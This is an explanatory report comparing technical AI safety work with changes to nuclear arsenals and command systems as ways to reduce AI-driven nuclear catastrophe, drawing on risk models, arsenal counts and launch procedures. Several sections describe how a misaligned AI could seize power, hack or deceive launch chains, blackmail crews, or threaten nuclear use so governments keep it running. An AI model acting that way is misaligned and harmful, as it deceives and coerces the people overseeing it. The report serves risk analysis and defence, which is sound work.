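# AI safety work or changes to nuclear forces: which better reduces the risk of an AI-driven nuclear catastrophe

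## What is the choice, and what risk is it about?

An AI-driven nuclear catastrophe is the detonation of many nuclear weapons, causing mass deaths, with the goals, errors or strategic effects of an artificial intelligence (AI) system as a main cause. People can reduce this risk by working on the AI so that it does not pursue goals its makers never intended. They can also guard against the means other than nuclear weapons by which such an AI could seize power, such as engineered diseases and hacking. Or they can change nuclear forces by holding fewer warheads, keeping more of them in storage, or making launch systems harder to misuse. Because money and skilled people are limited, the choice is about where an additional dollar or worker would reduce the risk most.

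Michael Aird, a researcher whose work on nuclear risk the think tank Rethink Priorities had supported, briefly made this comparison in a blog post, *8 possible high-level goals for work on nuclear risk* (2022). Aird was writing for the effective altruism movement, which looks for ways to do the most good with limited resources. Under the first goal, which concerns lasting damage to humanity's future, Aird included an "unusual subtype" in which nuclear detonations, or threats of them, might help an AI take over. If that danger deserves attention, Aird wrote, people should probably focus on the AI, for instance through technical research to prevent the relevant kinds of misalignment, or perhaps on one of the many other tools such an AI could use. Some nuclear work could still be warranted as part of a defence in depth, in which several layers of protection must all fail before a catastrophe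 happens, at least once more resources are available and people have taken the easier gains.

Aird did not firmly rank these options, calling both the focus on AI and the focus on other tools "plausible/likely" and the nuclear layer only "plausible". Aird also described the order of the eight goals as a "pretty unstable" view, and said of the AI item, "I've hardly thought about it". The post took about three hours to draft in late 2021, and Will Aldred helped edit it for a few hours the next year. Aird attached no probabilities or costs to the AI item, so the argument is best read as an early hypothesis.

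In *Nuclear arms reduction to lower AI risk*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one contributor argued that only a handful of weapons threaten the whole human population, and that people should secure those before worrying about weapons nobody can yet imagine. This is a fair criticism of some writing on AI, but it helps less with the present choice because bioweapons and hacking are known threats too.

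### Where the idea comes from

Aird took the mechanism from Joseph Carlsmith, then at the funder Open Philanthropy. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) examined the argument that advanced AI systems might permanently disempower humanity. The argument rests on the observation that money, computing capacity and influence help with nearly any objective, so a capable planner with a faulty objective will tend to have reasons to acquire them and to resist losing them.

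Carlsmith split the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070. The first three are that it becomes feasible to build powerful AI systems that plan and understand their strategic position, that there are strong incentives to build them, and that systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive enough to deploy. The last three are that some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage, that this grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans, and that this disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith estimated the overall probability at about 5% in 2021 and above 10% by May 2022, and described the original figure as subjective and highly unstable.

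Nuclear weapons play a very small part in Carlsmith's account of how an AI might gain power. Carlsmith listed eleven factors that could decide whether an AI's attempt succeeds, including secrecy, hacking, money, human labour and social influence. The last, "destructive capacity", covers biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, armed drones, mass surveillance, and attacks on food, water or the climate. Carlsmith meant the list as an illustration and added that an AI could gain power mainly by peaceful means, such as selling useful goods and services. A misaligned AI might also be unwilling to use the most violent methods, if its developers had managed to train them out.

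The 10% figure therefore cannot be used as the chance of an AI-driven nuclear catastrophe. It includes takeovers that do not involve nuclear weapons, and it leaves out catastrophes without a takeover, which could happen if an AI set off many warheads in a failed bid for power or through a malfunction.

### What the terms mean

Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of goals that its developers and users did not intend. In an example from Carlsmith, a trading system that loses money because it misjudged a share price is incompetent rather than misaligned, since it was trying to do what its designer wanted. Misaligned behaviour is competent work towards the wrong goal, more like an employee stealing from the firm than one giving a bad presentation. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) similarly defines a misaligned AI by the gap between its goals and those its designers want it to have.

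An AI takeover happens when one or more misaligned systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. A takeover tool is any means of gaining or keeping that power, such as nuclear weapons, bioweapons, hacking or persuasion. Policy documents often use the term "loss of control" instead. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) quotes the International AI Safety Report 2026, which applies the term to general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and takeover falls at the impossible end of that range.

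The risk is wider than takeover, however. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes several ways AI could undermine nuclear deterrence without being misaligned. For example, AI-based intelligence might locate missiles and submarines well enough to tempt a state into striking first. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), military escalation could also result from interactions among automated systems, human decisions and incomplete information, without any AI deciding to start a conflict. In *Technological developments that could increase risks from nuclear weapons*, Aird and Aldred rated advances in AI capabilities "medium/high" in importance for nuclear risk, though they called their ratings quick, rough guesses.

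These cases matter to the choice because technical AI safety may not address them. Technical AI safety is the research and engineering that aims to make AI systems pursue intended goals and to detect when they do not, but an AI that finds an enemy's submarines is already doing what its owners asked.

A state's nuclear force structure is how many nuclear weapons it has, of what kinds, where it keeps them and how ready they are to fire. Nuclear command and control is the set of people, procedures, sensors and communications through which a state detects attacks and orders or withholds nuclear use. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites estimates that the US network comprises 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Radars and satellites watch for missile launches, while other systems connect the president with advisers and carry orders to bombers,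 submarines and missile silos. The network has to work during and after an attack and prevent accidental or unauthorised use. These duties conflict, because making it easier for a valid order to get through may also make it easier for a false one.

### Changing leaders' choices and changing the weapons

*Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Opatowski, 2026), a compendium from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, sorts a decade of official proposals for reducing nuclear risk into eight categories, including arms control, crisis hotlines, doctrine, operational measures and the governance of new technology. For the question about AI, this report divides the proposals in another way that cuts across all eight categories.

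Some measures can make leaders less likely to order a launch without changing the weapons themselves. Examples are a joint statement that a nuclear war must never be fought, a doctrine that gives nuclear weapons a smaller role, and a hotline between capitals. Other measures change what the weapons can physically do. A state can scrap warheads, move them from deployment into storage, or take missiles off alert so that launching them requires more steps and more time.

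The line can be hard to draw. An arms treaty begins as a choice by leaders and ends in dismantled missiles. De-targeting is less physical than it sounds, because it changes where a missile is aimed but leaves it as able to fly as before. Opatowski found that it is the operational measure the five recognised nuclear-weapon states mention most. States without nuclear weapons more often ask for de-alerting, which adds a physical delay.

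Aird's post relies heavily on this division. Aird suggested that changing the odds that leaders would choose to attack cities seems roughly useless against an AI that uses nuclear weapons for its own ends, whereas changing the size and structure of forces could help. The first claim holds only if the AI does not act through the leaders by deceiving or pressuring them.

### Today's arsenals

*Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a count that the Federation of American Scientists keeps up to date, estimates that nine states held about 12,187 nuclear warheads at the start of 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles, available for use, and the rest were retired and awaiting dismantlement. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that 4,012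 warheads were on missiles or at bases with operational forces, and that 2,100 to 2,200 were on high alert. Nearly all of those on high alert were Russian or American, with smaller numbers held by France and the United Kingdom.

| State | Deployed | Military stockpile | Total, with retired warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 |
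| France | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 225 | 225 |
| India | about 12 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 0 | 60 | 60 |

The country figures come from Kristensen and colleagues. The American figure includes about 100 bombs at bases in Europe, and the Indian figure is the country's stockpile minus the warheads counted as in storage. The two sources agree closely, but the same researchers lead both, so neither is an independent check on the other. Governments keep the true numbers secret. New START, the treaty under which Russia and the United States used to declare their deployed strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

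The risk of an AI setting off many warheads, or of an accident, depends less on the total number of weapons than on where they are. Almost 60% of usable warheads are in storage, and people would have to fetch them and fit them to a missile or aircraft before they could be launched. China stores the vast majority of its warheads apart from their launchers, though Kristensen and Korda think it may now have a few dozen deployed. Arsenals are growing and moving to higher readiness. The number of usable warheads rose in 2025 for the ninth year in a row, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026).

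Militaries already use AI in nuclear command and control. Kristensen and Korda report that analysts assume it is used mainly for support, such as maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring, and not for targeting or launch authority. Secrecy makes this assumption hard to confirm.

### The risk as a chain

Carlsmith's method, which splits a bad outcome into steps and asks how likely each one is given those before it, also suits the nuclear question. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses a coarser version with three stages, a hazard, an event and a consequence. In one of its examples the hazard is a superintelligent AI, the event is its making of bioweapons and drones, and the consequence is human extinction. For nuclear weapons it helps to split the middle stage in two:

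Expected deaths = P(D) × P(N | D) × P(S | D, N) × H

P(D) is the chance that a dangerous AI exists. P(N | D) is the chance that, if it exists, it turns to nuclear weapons rather than relying only on other tools or peaceful means. P(S | D, N) is the chance that it then succeeds in causing many of them to detonate. H is the average number of deaths if it does.

Suppose the first two chances are 10% each and the third is 5%, which are invented numbers. The probability of the catastrophe is then 1 in 2,000. Halving any one of the three chances lowers it to 1 in 4,000, and halving H halves expected deaths. The effort needed to halve each one differs, and estimating it requires evidence.

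The links also depend on one another. An AI skilled enough to hide its goals from its developers is probably better than average at getting around nuclear safeguards. If safety research catches only the systems that hide their goals poorly, P(D) falls but P(S | D, N) rises among the systems that remain, so the total risk falls proportionally less than P(D) does.

The chain needs rewording for accidents. With a faulty warning aid, D is the chance that a flawed system is in service, N is the chance that its error reaches the people who decide on nuclear use, and S is the chance that they act on it. For an AI that upsets the balance between states, D can involve a system that works perfectly.

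| Kind of work | Example | Link it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety | Training and testing AI systems for intended goals | P(D) |
| Defences against other takeover tools | Protection against engineered diseases or hacking | P(S), where hacking is the way into nuclear systems; may raise P(N) if the AI switches tools |
| Measures on leaders' choices | Doctrine, declarations, hotlines | P(S), where the AI works through leaders |
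| Changes to force structure | Fewer warheads, more of them in storage | P(S) and H |
| Safeguards in command and control | Checks against false or unauthorised orders | P(S) |
| Preparation for the aftermath | Food supplies for a nuclear winter, the cooling that soot from burning cities could cause | H |

Most nuclear measures take effect after a dangerous AI exists, so they can still help if safety research has failed. That is the main reason to add them as a second layer of protection. Safety research acts at the start and, if it works, removes the bioweapons and hacking threats from that AI as well as the nuclear one.

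Changes to nuclear forces could also have a benefit outside the chain, by making accidental or deliberate nuclear war less likely even if no dangerous AI ever appeared. Rethink Priorities' *Intermediate goals for reducing risks from nuclear weapons*, another rough draft by Aird and Aldred, puts the yearly chance of a nuclear conflict of any kind at around 1%, and quite likely between 0.3% and 3%. At 1% a year, the chance of at least one such conflict over 28 years is about one in four. Two people could agree on every number in the chain and still rank the work differently because only one of them counts this benefit.

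## By what routes could AI lead to a nuclear catastrophe?

An AI would have to act through states' launch procedures to detonate nuclear warheads, whether deliberately or by mistake. These procedures make some routes to catastrophe much harder than others. The American procedures are the best documented.

### From warning to launch in the United States

Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president can ask for advice but does not need anyone's agreement, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. Firing the weapons takes many more people. *The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019), a comparison of all nine nuclear states, distinguishes the authority to order a launch from the ability to carry it out. States keep the authority at the top and divide the ability among people lower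 down, usually by requiring two of them to act together. An AI could target either the authority to order a launch or the ability to carry it out.

*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes the steps that would follow a surprise missile attack, drawing partly on interviews with former officials. Satellites spot the heat of the rocket engines almost at once. Warning teams at several command centres judge how likely the attack is to be real, and ground radars can confirm or contradict the satellites roughly ten minutes after launch. Satellites and radars rely on different physical principles, so a single fault is unlikely to affect both.

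If the warning looks credible, officers call an emergency conference and add more senior people, up to the president if necessary. Advisers describe the attack and the possible responses. A military aide who stays near the president carries a briefcase, the "football", which contains prepared strike plans and communications equipment. To give an order, the president proves their identity with a code on a card, the "biscuit". Separate codes unlock the weapons, and these go out to the crews with the order in a short encrypted message.

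Launch crews check that the launch order is authentic and then act together. Each squadron of 50 land-based missiles has five crews of two officers, and two crews can launch the missiles even if the other three refuse. Land-based missiles can launch about two minutes after the order arrives, and submarine missiles after about 15 minutes. Nobody can recall or disarm them in flight.

A missile from Russia would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a nearby submarine perhaps half that. The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts think the president would have less than ten minutes to decide whether to respond before the missiles land, because other steps would use up the rest of the time. The president can also wait, because bombers can take off early and submarines at sea might survive the attack.

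Knight-Boyle considers an accidental or unauthorised launch extremely unlikely because of locks, codes and two-person rules. None of these would stop a launch that the president ordered by mistake. Preventing such a launch depends on the people involved and how much time they have.

### How Russia and China differ

Russian doctrine gives the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president, but he, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff reportedly each have a nuclear briefcase. According to War on the Rocks, most reporting indicates that an order requires at least two of the three. Lewis and Tertrais say that the General Staff holds the launch codes and that the exact roles of the minister and the chief are unclear. If these reports are right, deceiving one Russian leader would not be enough to cause a launch, although one false warning could mislead all three.

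Russia also has a system, Perimetr, for retaliating after an attack has destroyed its leadership. It works only if someone in authority has already switched it on, nuclear weapons have exploded on Russian territory, and all contact with political and military leaders has been lost. Officers on duty can then send the launch order by rocket.

China's nuclear forces would generally take longer to use, because most of the warheads are in storage and cannot be fitted to missiles by hacking a computer. Orders come from the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) lists six stages of alert, from everyday readiness to a formal launch order.

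China may be giving up some of this delay. Erickson (2025), summarising a Pentagon report, describes a Chinese posture of "early-warning counterstrike", in which China would detect an incoming missile within 90 seconds and issue an alert within three to four minutes. The Pentagon also believes that China has loaded more than 100 of its new silos. Kristensen and colleagues, however, have not seen widespread loading in commercial satellite images, and they think the new silos and satellites do not prove that China has adopted a policy of launching on warning.

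### An AI gains control of the weapons

To fire nuclear weapons itself, an AI would have to convince crews that a false order was genuine, or bypass them and operate the equipment. A large launch would require doing this for many missiles under separate crews. A smaller unauthorised launch could still lead to catastrophe if the attacked country retaliated, but the outcome would then depend on that country's leaders.

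Older American command equipment is hard to hack because it is not connected to the internet. Knight-Boyle warns that it will become more exposed as the United States modernises it. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, in a 2022 chapter on military AI and global catastrophes, list AI-assisted hacking of nuclear command systems among six ways AI could raise nuclear risk. They say it is unclear whether AI will help defenders as much as attackers.

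Some nuclear weapons depend very little on computers, as Oliver Guest points out in Rethink Priorities' *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood of nuclear war*, a 2023 post about AI systems built for limited tasks. British submarine captains, for example, carry letters from the prime minister that tell them what to do after a nuclear attack on Britain, and hackers can't alter those letters through a network.

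An AI could also manipulate the crews who handle nuclear weapons. For *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 experts for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit. They describe how AI could use data from phones and social media to identify people with nuclear duties, then deceive, harass or blackmail large numbers of them at once. Their concern is mostly that these people would do their jobs badly. Getting enough of them to launch without a valid order would be much harder, because every step involves at least two people.

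Only a misaligned AI would attempt this break-in for its own ends, but a government or a criminal group could direct an obedient AI to try it. Authentication, locks and crews could stop either attempt, and neither AI could reach warheads in storage. This route faces more physical barriers than any other.

### An AI deceives the people in charge

A false warning gets around most of those barriers. If a president believes missiles are on their way, the order to retaliate will be genuine, the codes will be correct and the crews will have every reason to obey. An AI could make a warning system display an attack that is not happening, or send leaders forged messages that appear to come from people they trust.

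Several experts interviewed by Shaw and colleagues feared that an attacker could target everything a president reads and hears, which might lead to "good decisions based on bad information". Deepfake audio or video could reach a leader over an ordinary phone during a crisis. False information could also make a president doubt a real warning or the readiness and loyalty of the country's own forces. These are untested opinions, but leaders do fall for fakes. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-generated images and spread them online.

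A false attack could cause a launch only if it showed up on both satellites and radars, or if the president decided before the radars could report. Knight-Boyle thinks the second is possible under severe time pressure. Advisers would also ask whether an attack made sense, and they would find one more believable during a war or a crisis. In 2018 an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency pressed the wrong button and alerted residents to an incoming ballistic missile. The agency took 38 minutes to send a text message correcting the alert. The military had detected no missile, and no launch followed. Knight-Boyle raises the possibility that if the United States had been in a confrontation with a nuclear state, people might have suspected that hackers had disrupted the warning system.

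Suspicion of hacking could do harm even without a false alarm. Guest noted that leaders who already fear an attack may take little comfort from seeing none on their screens if they think someone has hacked the sensors.

Imitating the president would probably be harder than faking an attack. Officers would have time to check an order that arrived without any warning or crisis. Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that officers would ask why the president was calling and bring in senior advisers. The caller would also need the right code.

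A leader who waits until a warhead has exploded before retaliating cannot be fooled by a false warning of an attack. But a real attack could destroy land-based missiles in their silos, which gives a president a reason to launch them early. Relying less on silo-based missiles makes it easier to wait.

This route does not require misalignment, because a state or terrorist group could try to set off a nuclear war between two other countries using an AI that did exactly as it was told. Maas and colleagues call such a war "catalytic escalation". Measures aimed at leaders' choices can help here, because an AI that works by fooling leaders has to overcome whatever makes them reluctant to launch, such as a doctrine of waiting or a hotline to the supposed attacker.

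### An AI threatens nuclear use

An AI might gain more from threatening a launch than from causing one. It could claim to control some weapons, or to be able to trick two states into a war, and demand that governments leave it running or give it resources. The threat would work only if governments believed it, and proving the claim would be risky for the AI because a demonstration could show engineers where it had gained access.

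An AI might not need to prove that it had compromised a state's systems. Guest observed that states would struggle to verify whether a rival had handed launch decisions to an AI, so a state could bluff about this. An AI could exploit similar doubt. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that secret cyberattacks could leave a state unaware that someone had compromised its systems. A government that could not rule out a break-in might prefer to negotiate.

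Governments could weaken such a threat by checking and isolating their launch systems, or by taking missiles out of service until they had done so. The AI could not use warheads in distant storage. Smaller arsenals would help less, since even a few missiles aimed at cities would be a serious threat. A hotline could also help, because a government that had lost control of some weapons would urgently want to tell its rivals that it was not attacking them.

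If a government gave in and no nuclear weapon exploded, the result might be an AI takeover but not an AI-driven nuclear catastrophe. It would also be a nuclear catastrophe if the AI carried out its threat, or if another state misread the situation and fired first. An AI making threats on its own behalf would be misaligned, but people could also use an AI to make threats for them. This is the most speculative of the five routes. It is not among Guest's four pathways or the six listed by Maas and colleagues.

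### An AI fails inside the warning or advisory chain

An AI with no hostile goals could still misread sensor data and report an attack, or give a leader bad advice. Current AI systems can be brittle, meaning they fail in situations unlike their training data. This is a particular problem here because nobody has data from a nuclear war between two nuclear states. AI outside the command network could also pose a risk. Maas and colleagues point to electrical grids and intelligence systems, whose failures could spread into the network.

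Humans would then have to miss the error. People tend to trust automated systems too much, which psychologists call automation bias, and Guest worried that humans might keep launch authority in name while deferring to the machine. Shaw and colleagues report a related concern that a president could assume experienced staff had thought through a detailed, polished briefing that an AI wrote in seconds.

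Any step before the president's order offers a chance to catch the mistake. Radar data can conflict with the AI's output, an officer can question it, and the president can wait. After the president gives the order, the remaining checks establish only that the order is genuine. AI could also prevent some false alarms. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) describes AI as improving strategic warning while introducing new vulnerabilities that could lead to inadvertent escalation. It is not known which effect would be larger.

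In the most extreme case, a government lets an AI order a nuclear launch. Maas and colleagues found few states with serious interest in this. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, reviewed in July 2026, lists commitments to human control by the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom, and similar statements by India and Pakistan. These states have not agreed on what human control means or how to enforce it. A launch that a person approves because of a faulty AI warning might well count as under human control.

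Writers who think a state might let a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons often cite the Soviet "dead hand", which Rendall and colleagues call a precedent for automating launch decisions. But Lewis and Tertrais distinguish the fully automatic "dead hand", which the Soviet Union considered but never built, from Perimetr, in which officers still give the order. Perimetr is therefore better evidence that a state will let junior officers launch after its leaders are dead than that it will let a machine do so. Guest adds that Perimetr may have made a mistaken launch less likely, because leaders who knew that retaliation was assured had less reason to act on an uncertain warning.

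This route does not require misalignment, and technical AI safety helps only by making systems more reliable or showing when they are likely to fail. A misaligned AI in the same position would be more dangerous because it could choose the moment when people were most likely to believe it.

### AI shifts the balance between states

Deterrence depends on each side believing that the other could retaliate after an attack. AI that tracks submarines and mobile missile launchers could weaken that belief and tempt a state to strike first. Guest stressed that a state's fear of losing its ability to retaliate, known as second-strike capability, is dangerous even if its weapons would survive an attack.

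Competition over AI itself could have a similar effect. Rendall and colleagues argue that states can count missiles but cannot reliably measure each other's AI, so two rivals might both expect to win a war. Each might also fear that the other was about to gain a sudden, decisive lead. The same race could push states to automate nuclear decisions and spend less effort on AI safety, which would make the other routes more dangerous.

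There are good reasons to doubt that AI will make a disarming attack possible. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat such an attack even if a superintelligent AI planned it. Guest noted that an attacker who found the submarines would still have to destroy almost all of them at once. Missiles in silos do not rely on hiding. The United States could also supposedly track Russian submarines for much of the Cold War, and no nuclear attack resulted. But these arguments may not reassure leaders in a crisis, when being wrong could mean losing their weapons.

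Codes and locks offer no protection on this route, because the leader would have deliberately ordered the launch. States would have to act earlier, by making their forces harder to destroy, reassuring their rivals or limiting the race. This route doesn't require misaligned AI, so technical AI safety work would do little directly to prevent it.

### One estimate of the added risk

Guest estimated that four AI pathways together raise the likelihood of nuclear war over the next 30 years by around 30% in relative terms, so a 10% chance would become 13%. Guest divided this increase roughly as follows.

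| Pathway | Share of the added risk | Closest route |
|---|---|---|
| AI weakens second-strike capability | 45% | Shifted balance |
| States hand launch decisions to AI | 30% | Failure inside the chain |
| AI gives leaders worse information | 20% | Deceived leaders |
| Autonomous conventional weapons cause escalation | 5% | Failure or shifted balance |

The last pathway includes, for example, two countries' autonomous weapons escalating a clash faster than people can intervene. Guest gave it little weight, noting that violence between nuclear powers has often stopped short of nuclear war.

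Aird and Aldred's rough figure of a 1% yearly chance of nuclear conflict implies about a 26% chance over 30 years. Raising that 30-year risk by 30% gives 34%. Of the extra eight percentage points, about three and a half would come from weaker second-strike capability and less than half a point from autonomous weapons. This is only an illustration, because the 1% figure may already include some effect of AI, and it covers nuclear conflicts of any size.

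The estimate is one researcher's quick judgement, made without a formal model. Guest did most of the reading in early 2022, wrote the main ideas that August and made quick edits in May 2023. Guest warned that more careful research might change the numbers significantly. The estimate also rests on the assumption that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on a very large scale, does not arrive. That assumption looks weaker now. Rendall and colleagues report that many people expect AI to match humans at most cognitive work within a decade, and that a few think it already does.

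More importantly for the choice between AI safety and nuclear work, the estimate leaves out misaligned AI that seeks power, so it gives almost no information about the risk that technical AI safety is best placed to reduce. It does suggest that a substantial risk could remain even if nobody ever built such an AI. Guest attributed the largest share of the risk to second-strike capability, where safety research can help least.

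### The argument that people will start the war

A June 2026 guest commentary in AI Frontiers argues that no government would let an AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, partly because opponents could manipulate its inputs and it would have no nuclear war to learn from. According to the commentary, researchers and funders have focused too much on this possibility, encouraged by films and by war games in which language models often choose nuclear strikes.

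The main argument is political. A decision to use nuclear weapons would be the most important of a leader's life, and leaders are unlikely to hand it to AI because they rarely lack confidence in their own judgement. Authoritarian rulers are even less willing to give up control. In China, authority over nuclear weapons belongs to the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party. The article cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which involved using AI for nuclear decisions. Armed forces also have less to gain from AI in nuclear war than in conventional war, where they need it to find and hit moving targets repeatedly, whereas nuclear plans mostly concern large targets chosen in advance.

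AI Frontiers argues that the danger lies in how AI changes people's decisions. States may feel less secure as they race for better AI. Deepfakes, faulty analysis and overconfidence may cause them to misjudge each other. AI-assisted weapons may also leave them less time to think, especially hypersonic gliders, which can manoeuvre around radars and missile defences. The article therefore prioritises limits on such weapons over symbolic promises not to give AI control of nuclear launches.

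This is a strong case against expecting governments to delegate launch soon, but it applies less well to some nuclear states. Rendall and colleagues suggest that automation might appeal to a weaker state that was losing ground, and such a state might have more to fear from a surprise attack than from a faulty machine. The American law that AI Frontiers cites is also a weaker barrier than it sounds. As quoted by the Arms Control Association, it states that AI "should not compromise" the principle of human action in carrying out the president's decisions, but this is a statement of policy, which a later Congress could change.

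The argument does not cover an AI that acts without permission. Even if a government refuses to give an AI control of its weapons, the AI could still try to break into the launch system or deceive the president. The article's own examples of leaders misled by fake images make deception more plausible. Leaders may also refuse to follow an AI's advice against their own judgement, as the article predicts, but still base that judgement on information that an AI selected.

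Hypersonic gliders are launched on rockets, and satellites can detect the heat of a rocket launch almost immediately. This qualifies AI Frontiers' claim that hypersonic weapons could cut the time for a decision from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. Knight-Boyle expects warning teams to lose mainly the ability to predict where the weapon will land. That could still be dangerous, since a leader might assume the worst.

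### Which measures affect which routes

The table shows where each kind of work could interrupt a route. "Yes" means that the work acts directly on a necessary step, not that it would be enough by itself. Defences against engineered diseases do not act on any of the nuclear routes, but they could still limit what a hostile AI could do overall.

| Intervention | Unauthorised control | Deceived leaders | Nuclear threats | Failure inside the chain | Shifted balance |
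|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety | Yes, if the AI acts for itself | Yes, if the AI acts for itself | Yes, if the AI acts for itself | Partly, by making errors rarer | Little |
| Defences against hacking | Yes | Partly; they protect sensors but cannot stop every fake message | Yes | Little | Partly, by making forces harder to disable |
| Defences against engineered diseases | No | No | No | No | No |
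| Keeping AI out of launch decisions | Partly, by removing a way in | Little | Partly, by removing a way in | Yes | Little |
| Better checks on warnings and orders | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Little |
| Fewer warheads, or more in storage | Yes | Partly; storage adds time, and cuts reduce deaths | Partly | Partly; storage adds time, and cuts reduce deaths | Could help or harm, depending on whether the force could survive an attack |
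| Doctrine, hotlines and treaties | Little | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |

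## How much harm could nuclear weapons do, and would a power-seeking AI want to use them?

The value of blocking any of these routes depends on how likely an AI would be to use it and how many people would die if it did. Climate scientists have studied how many people a nuclear war could kill for more than forty years, mostly without considering AI. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, brought the two subjects together by asking whether an AI could kill everyone.

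### Would a nuclear war kill everyone?

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tested the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, by looking for such a scenario. The study examined whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. A disaster that left only a few thousand people alive would not count as extinction, because even a group that small might eventually restore the population. Michael Vermeer, a scientist who worked on the study, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*.

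The team examined nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the planet. In the nuclear scenario, they supposed that an AI could launch all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, a generous assumption because most are retired or in storage. They concluded that some people would probably still survive. Humans are too numerous and too scattered for the explosions to reach them all, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland. Even if the AI targeted the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs.

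The team worried more about the other two tools, disease and heat-trapping gases. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave over 800,000 alive, but a combination of diseases could probably kill nearly everyone it reached. The AI would then have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, which quotes the study at length, the team could not decide whether this was a likely extinction risk and could not rule it out. They called the heating scenario a true extinction threat. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for centuries. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's yearly output of plastic, could make the Earth uninhabitable. The team was unsure how much an AI would add to that danger.

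Vermeer listed four things an AI would need in order to cause extinction:

- extinction as an objective
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep going after the people who maintained it had died

The team thinks an AI that lacked any of these would fail, and that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. A catastrophe that leaves survivors would require much less. A faulty warning system could help start a nuclear war without having any objective, and it would not need to outlast the war.

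The nuclear finding also depends on today's arsenals and on an AI using one tool at a time. Geist, another RAND researcher, told The Debrief that existing weapons could probably not cause extinction, but that a country could build an arsenal that plausibly would, through fallout and other effects. The RAND team noted that a disease would not have to be quite as lethal to cause extinction if an AI also fired nuclear weapons at the surviving population centres. A much smaller population would also be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

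The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise public awareness of threats to humanity's survival, replied that RAND's standard was too demanding because an AI seeking control would not have to kill everyone. Conquerors usually win by showing their strength and destroying enough of their opponents' ability to resist. The group gave the example of the Netherlands, which surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 of the country's roughly 9 million people, or about 0.01%. Once an AI had control, it argued, the AI could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

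The reply is right that humanity could lose control without going extinct, but the Dutch example is weaker than it looks. Germany carried out the bombing on the fifth day of an invasion, when it already had an army in the country that could occupy it. Nuclear explosions might help an AI defeat a government, but to replace that government the AI would need something like that army, such as people or machines that carried out its orders, and the explosions would not provide them.

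The choice between AI safety and nuclear work depends partly on how much weight someone gives to extinction. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* agreed that nuclear war is not a direct extinction risk, and wrote that concern for future generations favours work on AI and, to a lesser extent, on biological threats. But the commenter thought the post underrated the lasting damage from a war that wrecked the nuclear powers. Such a war, they wrote, could disrupt international cooperation, endanger liberal democracy, and release stocks of bioweapons just as defences against them were failing. Someone who counts deaths rather than the chance of extinction has a simpler reason to care about nuclear weapons, because a large war could kill billions.

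### From burning cities to famine

Most of those deaths would come from hunger, many of them in countries that no warhead had hit. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review the US Congress requested, traces the steps from the explosions to their effects on the food supply.

The heat of a nuclear explosion can ignite materials kilometres away. The blast wave that follows can put out some flames, but it also starts new fires by damaging buildings and leaves rubble that may smoulder and flare up later. If there is enough fuel and the weather is suitable, separate fires can merge into a firestorm, in which hot air rises in a powerful column. Wind can instead produce a conflagration, a fire that spreads along a front. A firestorm carries smoke much higher than a conflagration does, according to *Upper Atmosphere Smoke Injection from Large Areal Fires*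 (2020).

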